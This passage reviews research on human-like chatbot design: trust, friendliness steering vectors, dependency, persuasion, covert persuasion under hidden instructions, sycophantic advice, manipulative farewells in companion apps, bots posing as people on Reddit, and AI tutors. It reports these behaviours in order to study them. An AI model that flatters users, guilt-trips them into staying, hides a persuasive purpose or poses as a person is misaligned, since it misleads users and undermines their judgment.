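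The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using a game with real money at stake. Each participant started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The game tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. A participant who sent 40 points had 60 left, and the chatbot received 120. She ended with 120 points if it returned half and 60 if it kept everything. People sent almost exactly as much to the most human-like chatbot as to the plainest one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations (SD), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of even 0.2 SD, which most researchers would call small. Participants' stated trust did not rise overall either.

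This is good evidence against the idea that a name and a warm tone make people trust a chatbot with anything, but it is weaker evidence about advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so sending it points meant betting on its generosity. Someone who declines that bet might still trust its advice about a mortgage. The conversations were also short, typed and about unimportant topics, and the four versions differed only modestly in human-likeness because they all ran on the same fluent model.

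People did send more messages to the most human-like chatbot than to the plainest (a difference of 0.25 SD), perhaps partly because the human-like one wrote more.

The average result on trust may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more eager to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, the chatbot with a human-like appearance but no sociability had the opposite effect on all three. The researchers conclude that the risks of human-like design depend on culture, but they call the country results exploratory, and the evidence from them is weak. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect an effect of 0.4 SD but not a small one. Testing six outcomes in six countries under three versions also gives 108 comparisons, about five of which would look significant by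 chance alone. Still, the Brazilian results are worth testing again because they point in the same direction on several outcomes.

### Trust and competence

The design changes made the chatbot seem more human, but people did not trust it more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether people think a chatbot is competent and shares their goals, and the changes did not affect either opinion.

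Research on advice suggests the same thing. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) linked taking ChatGPT's advice to crediting it with reasoning, but not to crediting it with consciousness. This is the finding that Freire and colleagues describe. Crediting ChatGPT with reasoning may not be what leads people to take its advice, since someone who already respects a model's answers may call it intelligent for that reason.

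*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) instead pooled 146 studies in which participants dealt with either a person or a machine that performed equally well. Participants trusted the two about equally and felt about equally in control of events, but they treated the machine less generously. If people don't trust a person more than an equally competent machine, giving the machine a human first name probably wouldn't increase trust much. However, the studies go back to 2003, and many of the machines in them were far simpler than a modern chatbot.

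### A dial for friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested over a month what a friendly chatbot does to people who use it every day, which four minutes of small talk can't show. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They varied the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a technique that changes a model's internal computation.

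A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it picks the next word. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each with two possible replies in the same conversation. In the relationship-seeking reply, the AI showed personality, humour and simulated emotion, claimed experiences of its own and took an interest in the user. The other reply was formal and distant. They then trained a single list of numbers, v, so that adding v to the activations at one middle layer would make the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it would make the distant reply more likely.

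During the trial, the activations h at that layer became h + λv. The model behaves normally when λ is 0, while +1 adds the whole vector and −1 subtracts it. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose linearly with λ, and the text stayed coherent.

Written instructions can also make a model friendly, but users can override them. The researchers simulated users who demanded a change of style halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. The steered model's score for relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only instructions moved by about four points.

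The dial changed both sycophancy and friendliness. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People with the friendlier versions therefore probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. That matters little for judging how today's friendly chatbots affect people, because warmth and agreement often come together, but it matters more to a company that hopes to build a chatbot that is warm but candid.

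The trial began with 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. They talked to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started finished. Each person was randomly assigned to one of five settings, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5, and to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or British policy. Whether the model remembered earlier sessions was also randomized, but this made little difference.

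Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Comparing the two trials helps separate the effect of repeated contact from that of a first impression, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The main comparison in both trials is between everyone whose chatbot was set to the positive half of the dial and everyone whose chatbot was set to the negative half. This compares a friendly chatbot with a deliberately distant one, so the differences may well be larger than those between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one.

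### Liking less, wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person can enjoy gambling less and less and still find it hard to stop. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each session how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking each week how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

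People found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The friendly chatbots' engagement ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session, while the distant ones' rose by 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. Because the advantage of friendliness shrinks with use, the ratings of single exchanges that companies use in training overstate its lasting appeal.

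Wanting, as measured by sadness at parting, grew in every group over the month. This sadness averaged 6 points higher among users of friendly versions and rose slightly faster for them. Much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. Yet people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on. Users of friendly versions felt more understood than users of distant ones, by 10 points on average, but their ratings fell faster. The excitement of a human friendship also wears off, but one would expect mutual understanding to deepen in the meantime.

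The researchers then looked at how each person's ratings changed over time. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call dependency formation. They estimate that one additional person will show this pattern for every 23 people who get a friendly version instead of a distant one. The estimate rises to one for every 11 when the friendly version discusses personal matters and the distant one discusses policy.

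"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The researchers sorted nearly everyone into one of four patterns, so a slight change in someone's ratings could be enough to put them in this one. The trial also did not test whether anyone had trouble stopping. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for counting people in difficulty.

To measure attachment through behaviour instead of ratings, the study let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single conversation. But users of friendly and distant versions said goodbye about equally often on average, because many users of the coldest version did so too. Among users of the coldest version who said goodbye, about 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

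### The effect of a moderate dose

In this trial, engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell again at full strength, where people may have found the displays of emotion and claims of lived experience excessive. Testing only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the peak and made the effect of friendliness look smaller than it is.

Ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 chat models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by almost one point a year, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. If companies kept making their chatbots more relationship-seeking, users' attachment would probably increase for a while before the effect wore off.

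A smaller experiment suggests another way that extra human-likeness can backfire. People unconsciously copy each other's use of small words such as pronouns and articles, and those who do it more tend to get along better. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 Americans chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either copied their style in this way or kept its own style throughout. Copying lowered people's satisfaction by 0.35 SD, and they even judged the copying chatbot less adaptive. Brandt and Wang think its shifting style made it seem incoherent.

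They also varied the chatbot's picture. Some participants had no avatar, some picked one from a gallery, and some generated their own from a written description. Generating an avatar increased participants' rapport with the chatbot, but this effect may have little to do with human-likeness, since people tend to value what they have made themselves. Each of the six groups had only about 27 people, and the researchers tested six main outcomes, so both findings need repeating.

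### Loneliness and mental health

In the month-long British trial, people were in a slightly better mood after talking to friendly versions than to distant ones (2.5 points out of 100), which might justify some extra attachment, but the advantage shrank from session to session. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and found no difference between the friendly and distant versions. For emotional health, the estimated difference was 0.00 SD, with a margin of 0.05 either way, which rules out an average effect of any practical size.

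The researchers stress that friendliness brought no benefit, but the same figure means it also did no measurable harm to the average participant's mental health. The figure can't show how friendliness affects people who are already close to a crisis, since a general sample contains few of them.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal and emotional matters for a month ended 0.06 SD worse off emotionally than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not. The researchers therefore suspect that personal conversations did no direct harm but deprived people of a benefit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison with the one-conversation group is between two trials and was not randomized.

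OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested the human voice, a cue that the British trial lacked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text only, a voice with a professional and distant manner, or a voice with a more engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine groups. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

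People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did have consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and people who are having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. They write that heavy voluntary use is associated with dependence, but that the trial does not establish that the assigned conditions caused it.

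*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's parallel report on the trial, is more favorable to voice. After adjusting for time spent, it found that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. This adjustment is a problem because the version people get can affect how long they use it. Suppose an engaging voice keeps ordinary users talking for half an hour a day, while only the loneliest users type for that long. Comparing half-hour users would then make voice look beneficial even if it helped no one. The unadjusted comparison of the groups avoids this bias.

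Even so, the lack of an effect is less informative here than in the British trial. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. People with a voice version could also type. The text chatbot's replies contained more emotional cues than those of either voice, so text was more human-like in that respect. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, by which time some might already have developed.

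Design might also affect people by changing how much they use the AI. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set topic. That is a count within a small group, but many people would use such a product that way at home.

### Warmer models, more mistakes

A chatbot's friendly manner might also affect users by changing the quality of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten conversations, then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

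The warm models gave about seven more wrong answers per hundred questions than the original models. The gap grew to 11 when users included a false belief in their question, such as asking for the capital of France and saying they thought it was London. It was largest, at about 12, when users mentioned that they were sad, and these users might most want a warm reply.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the extra errors came from the warmth or from retraining itself. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies written in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, which suggests that retraining alone does not explain the extra errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length barely changed the gap in errors. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics,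 they did about as well as before, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge. The warmth training apparently left most of their knowledge intact but gave accuracy less weight in conversational answers.

A plausible explanation is that people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or tell white lies, and a model trained on human writing learns warmth and inaccuracy together. If so, developers might be able to separate them. The experiment did not include a model trained on replies that were both affectionate and strict about facts, so it does not show that companies have to choose between warmth and accuracy. All five models also date from 2024.

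The experiment measured mistakes that people might adopt, but it had no human users, so it could not measure how many they would adopt. That depends on how carefully people check, which is a question for experiments on sycophancy and persuasion.

### Beliefs, values, actions and lasting ability

These experiments provide more evidence about accurate beliefs than about the other three parts of agency. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a friendly chatbot instead of a distant one for a month raised people's ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points out of 100, and their belief that AI really is conscious by 5. It also moved their view of the chatbot 14 points toward "friend", though on average they still placed it nearer to "tool". A month after a single conversation, people's belief that AI really is conscious had not shifted.

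This supports the empirical half of Marchegiani's argument, that talking with chatbots can give people false beliefs about them, and adds that the chatbot's design matters. It does not support the philosophical half, because the researchers did not test whether anyone made a different decision as a result.

None of the experiments tested whether people's choices fitted their own values. The closest result is that users of friendly versions became 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than users of distant versions. A single conversation had no such effect. Someone who finds they enjoy talking to software may have learned something about themselves. If they come to want it more while enjoying it less, they have more reason to doubt that the desire reflects their values.

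The measure most relevant to action is reliance. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Friendly versions raised the combined score by 2.7 points out of 100, which was only just statistically significant. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6 points, about three times as much. Acting on good advice does not reduce agency, but relying on a chatbot more than its usefulness explains is dependence. People relied slightly more on friendly chatbots without finding them more helpful, so the trial offers weak evidence of dependence.

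None of the main results of these experiments comes from a test of what people could still do after the chatbot was gone. Kirk and colleagues measured people's competence in both conversation topics before and after the month, but their main findings do not include it. None of these studies has shown whether human-like design causes a lasting loss of skill. To find out, researchers would have to give one group of pupils a warm AI tutor and another group a plain one on the same model, then test both groups without any tutor some months later.

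## Experiments on deception, persuasion and flattery

A chatbot can mislead people about what it is, what it feels, or what is true of the world. A scammer's cloned voice misleads a mother about who is calling. A companion app that pleads with its user to stay misleads the user about its feelings, if it has none. An assistant that tells a selfish boyfriend he behaved well misleads him about his own conduct. An "AI" label would expose only the first of these deceptions. A chatbot can also change someone's mind without deception, by using true statements and sound arguments.

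### Passing as a person

In the standard version of Turing's imitation game, the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 such games, each lasting up to five minutes, with students in San Diego and paid participants online. If judges can't tell the two apart, they should pick the machine about half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B in 56%, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, in 23%.

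The researchers instructed GPT-4.5 and Llama to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they gave the models some background information and told them only to convince the judge that they were human, the win rates fell to 36% and 38%. The models had the same knowledge in both versions, so the human-like manner clearly made the difference. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models are better at appearing human-like than at working out how to do so. A person can make up for this weakness by writing a paragraph of instructions.

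Even in longer games of fifteen minutes, judges picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%. Judges mostly made small talk. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Frequent chatbot users did no better than other people. All the judges knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it, whereas someone flirting with a stranger on a dating app has less reason to check.

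Voice assistants were much easier to detect, at least in 2025. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short recorded conversations and judged whether one of the speakers was human. They judged the nine assistants to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The assistants were nearly as coherent as people, but listeners could recognize them by their flat rhythm, weak emotion and lack of "ums" and breaths. Unlike the judges of typed conversations, listeners who were familiar with AI did better (79% correct, against 64% for the least familiar). Scripts read aloud by speech software fooled listeners more often than most of the assistants did, which is worrying because a scammer can write the script.

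Scammers also impersonate particular people. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (*Who are you?*, 2026) built a chatbot from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on that researcher's friends and colleagues. In 7 of 10 rounds, participants chose the chatbot over a friend imitating the researcher, but in 13 of 20 they chose the real researcher over the chatbot. Random guessing would produce a result at least as lopsided about a third of the time in the first comparison and a quarter of the time in the second, so the study provides little evidence of how well such imitation works.

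Official fraud figures do not show how much AI adds either. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total includes fake bank staff, officials and relatives, and does not separate the scams that used AI. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials, which shows that the method is in use but not how common it is. The "Hi mum" text shows that impostors can deceive people without a voice. Still, if a father pays because an imitation of his daughter's voice convinces him, the same words in a stranger's voice would not have worked.

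### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested undisclosed AI on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators learned of the experiment afterwards and complained, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team later decided not to publish.

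Their preliminary summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives the results for 478 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies, based only on the post, earned a delta 17% of the time. Replies that also used guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics earned one 18% of the time. Replies from a model trained to write like successful members of the community earned one 9% of the time. Human comments earned a delta about 3% of the time.

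The gap between bots and humans is probably inflated. Human members comment on whatever they like, often carelessly, while the researchers' software wrote sixteen drafts for each post and chose one through a knockout contest. A delta is also partly a public courtesy, not just a report of a changed mind. The comparison among the bots is more informative because the researchers assigned the versions at random. The version trained to sound most like the community's members did worst. It ran on a single retrained model while the others used a mixture, so its style may not explain the result. But the result doesn't support the idea that blending in makes a bot persuasive.

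According to the summary, nobody voiced a suspicion that the comments came from AI. The invented life stories need to be judged separately from the writing style. The quality of an argument about teachers' pay doesn't depend on who makes it, but "I am a survivor and I disagree with you" has force only if it is true. A reader who changes her mind because of that sentence would have wanted to know that no survivor wrote it, so it fails Marchegiani's materiality test. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the identities and claims to authority in 1,532 of the comments. But the Zurich team did not assign those identities at random, so the comments can't show how many minds the false biographies changed.

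### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on persuasion suggest that chatbots succeed mainly through the amount of information they supply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

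Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 13, compared with a non-political chat. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters the researchers had coached using the AI itself. Participants also rated the limited version 7.5 points more human-like, so the change that made the AI seem more like a person also made it less persuasive. The main loss was information, as the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead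 of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. This is a correlation among 13 groups, and it doesn't show whether people weigh each claim or simply assume that a long list means a strong case.

The accuracy of the claims mattered much less than their quantity. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants felt they had learned as much from them. Participants' belief that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier and larger study led by Hackenburg, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasiveness raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how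 to argue by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual added little. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. By this test, most of what the chatbots did in these experiments looks like persuasion, which respects a person's agency. But few people can inspect 37 claims in 15 minutes. Someone who gives up checking and goes along with the longer list has exercised little judgment, even if each claim was open to challenge.

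The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Whether it helps to seem human

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and politics. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the pairings where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was not clearly more persuasive than people. By contrast, the larger political study found only a small benefit from tailoring, and the Zurich replies gained only a point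 from it, so the effect of personal facts may depend on the model and the setting.

About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 realised that it was an AI, and participants who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. They may have believed this because the arguments were unusually good. The experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) avoid this problem. Every participant discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with the same kind of AI, but the researchers told some of them that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many regarded an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

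Tomaino's result concerns exercise times, a trivial subject, and people might defend a view about abortion against any opponent. Still, contrary to the usual worry, believing that an opponent is human can protect people in a dispute over opinions, because they defend their views against someone they might win over. The result also fits the money game, in which a name and a warm tone did not increase trust. Human-likeness matters more when listeners must take the speaker's word for something, as when a daughter says she is in trouble or a survivor gives testimony.

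### Using the same power to correct beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used a persuasive chatbot to correct false beliefs. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

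This looks like a clear gain in agency, because people ended with more accurate beliefs after considering evidence about their own reasons. A patient expert might have given them some of the same benefit, but few people have access to one who knows both the melting point of steel and the details of the moon landings. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average reduction of 0.45 SD across nine such trials.

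Human-likeness seems to have contributed little beyond fluent conversation. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds by about as much as people who knew it was an AI. This differs from Tomaino's finding that the AI label helps, perhaps because people given detailed evidence attend to it whoever presents it. Neither study suggests that a chatbot needs to pose as a person to do this kind of good.

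The technique does not guarantee more accurate beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to reject them. The people in Costello's experiment became better informed because the researchers asked for a correction and the model mostly told the truth. Users have no control over what a model has been instructed to argue, and Hackenburg's evidence suggests they have little ability to check whether what it says is true.

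### Quiet persuasion in everyday use

Experiments of this sort pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot that argues openly. A company that wanted to influence its users would more likely do it quietly, in conversations about something else. In an experiment with 3,160 American voters, Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search and voice and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users had the assistant without that instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

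One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet persuasion (0.034 SD). The researchers estimate that these effects would have shifted a ballot vote on the policy by about 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen a topic that could arise in many conversations, and they added economic news and suggested questions when it arose too rarely, but 40% of the users they were trying to persuade never saw it mentioned. If the instruction had no effect on those people, the effect on the other 60% would be 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 SD, which is still small, and most of them had seen only a few passing remarks. When the researchers asked people to discuss social media with an assistant that quietly favoured it, opinion rose by 0.17 SD and was still 0.10 SD higher three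 weeks later. So the assistant could persuade people without announcing its purpose, as long as they were discussing the relevant subject.

The gap is tenfold partly because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended. If that effect faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg's experiment did, only about 0.05 SD would remain some months later. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone may use an assistant, although the weekly surveys showed no clear sign of a growing effect.

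These results are reassuring about elections but less so about private decisions. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a study in which chatbots moved voters before the American, Canadian and Polish elections several times as much as a typical political advertisement does, but finds no sign of comparable influence outside experiments. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but many ask which job to take or whether to forgive somebody, and asking gives the chatbot the opening that the hidden persuader lacked.

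Everyone in the Velez experiment knew that the assistant was an AI, so labeling it as one would not have warned them about its instructions. The assistant might not have needed to say anything false, since Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every stated fact is correct. The influence came from a purpose that users could not see, and an assistant can have a hidden purpose whether its manner is plain or charming.

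### Claimed feelings and difficult goodbyes

A chatbot that openly presents itself as an AI can still suggest feelings it may lack. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) grade systems by what they claim about themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner claims nothing. An assistant may talk like a person but remind users that it is a machine. A fitness coach that says "I believe in you!" implies that it has a mind without saying so, and some systems explicitly claim emotions and a lasting self. Babel and colleagues would allow such explicit claims only in emergencies, for example when a chatbot tells a suicidal person that it would miss them.

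Their definition of deception is so broad that even the phrase "I think" counts as hiding the truth, which would make nearly every chatbot deceptive, along with much ordinary software. Their requirement that designers justify each claim by what it does for the user is more useful. A coach's encouragement may get a user out for a run, while an app's claim that it will be lonely mainly serves the company that wants her to stay.

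*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied such claims at the moment a user tries to leave, using 1,200 farewells from six popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the app tried to delay the user. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or neglecting the companion. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photograph or a secret. A few ignored the goodbye or described the character as physically holding the user back. One app, the wellbeing companion Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companion apps can evidently do without them.

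In experiments with American adults, the manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. The absolute increase was smaller than this suggests, because people normally send almost nothing after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Many also felt manipulated and became more inclined to give up the app, especially when the reply was needy or controlling.

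Chatting for an extra minute is a small loss, but it clearly departs from the person's intention, since she had just said what she meant to do. Guilt needs a human-like character, because people don't feel guilty about closing a spreadsheet. But the most effective tactic was hinting that the user would miss something, and television serials and news alerts exploit that kind of curiosity without pretending to have feelings. The experiments did not compare the same tactics with and without a human-like character, so they can't show how much the character added. They do show that a company can use such a character against its users, and the example of Flourish suggests that companies can choose not to.

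### Flattering advice

A chatbot can flatter users without claiming to have feelings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers then ran experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either readily took their side or was more likely to question them.

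After a single conversation with the flattering model, people were surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward advice that makes people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends.

The researchers also made the tone of the advice warmer or more neutral while keeping its content the same, and this made no difference to the effect. Kirk's friendliness dial, by contrast, changed content and tone together. People were misled by the verdict that they had done nothing wrong, whether the tone was warm or neutral. Warmth may still matter earlier, because training a model to be warm can make it more likely to agree with its users.

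The experiments recorded what people intended to do but did not check whether they later apologised. Backing down is also not always right. Someone whose partner bullies her may need to hear that she has done nothing wrong, and an adviser who always recommends reconciliation would be more dangerous for her than a sycophantic chatbot. But the chatbot would tell her she had done nothing wrong whether or not it was true, so its support doesn't help her work out whether she is at fault.

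### Cognitive surrender

People may also accept a wrong answer from an AI that makes no attempt to flatter or persuade them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own judgment. Cognitive surrender differs from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where the person still decides what to add up and notices if the total is absurd.

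Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others.

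People consulted the assistant on more than half the puzzles. In the first experiment, compared with people working alone, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about four times out of five. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even though some of its answers were wrong.

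People who used the assistant ended up with less accurate beliefs because they stopped checking its answers, though they were still able to. The puzzles were short enough to check in a minute, and people working alone solved some that others got wrong with the assistant's help. Following a source that is usually right can still be sensible, and checking every answer would defeat the purpose of asking. If the assistant had been right nine times out of ten, following it without checking would have raised average accuracy by 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15 = 21 points.

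Shaw and Nave did not vary how human-like the assistant was. Its fluent, confident explanations may have lowered people's guard, or people may have relied on it as they would on any tool that had worked before. The pattern persisted under time pressure. It also persisted when people were paid for each correct answer and given immediate feedback, though they then rejected more of the faulty advice. At least part of the surrender therefore came from not making an effort that people could make when they had a reason to.

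## Trials of AI tutors

Of all the uses of AI, tutoring has the strongest case for enhancing agency, because a good tutor tries to teach pupils to work without help. But a pupil who surrenders her judgment to an AI on her homework loses more than someone who does so on a puzzle, because she also misses the practice. Her answers look right, so neither she nor her teacher may notice. To find out whether an AI tutor has taught pupils anything, researchers need an unaided test, which measures what pupils can do once they no longer have the AI.

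### Answers or hints

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial in mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's material. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their textbook and notes, with a plain chatbot called GPT Base, or with a guided tutor called GPT Tutor.

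Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked the same on screen. The hidden instructions for GPT Base contained the problem and told the model to help solve it, following the pupil's wishes. The instructions for GPT Tutor also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. They told the model to ask what the pupil had done so far, start with as small a hint as possible, and never reveal the full solution.

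In one problem, pupils had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base would usually give the answer to a pupil who asked for it. GPT Tutor had instructions to start by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she took the number in front of x and said the slope was 2, it would warn her that the equation was not yet in the form y = mx + c (the correct slope is 2/3). She would still have to use the point herself to get 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

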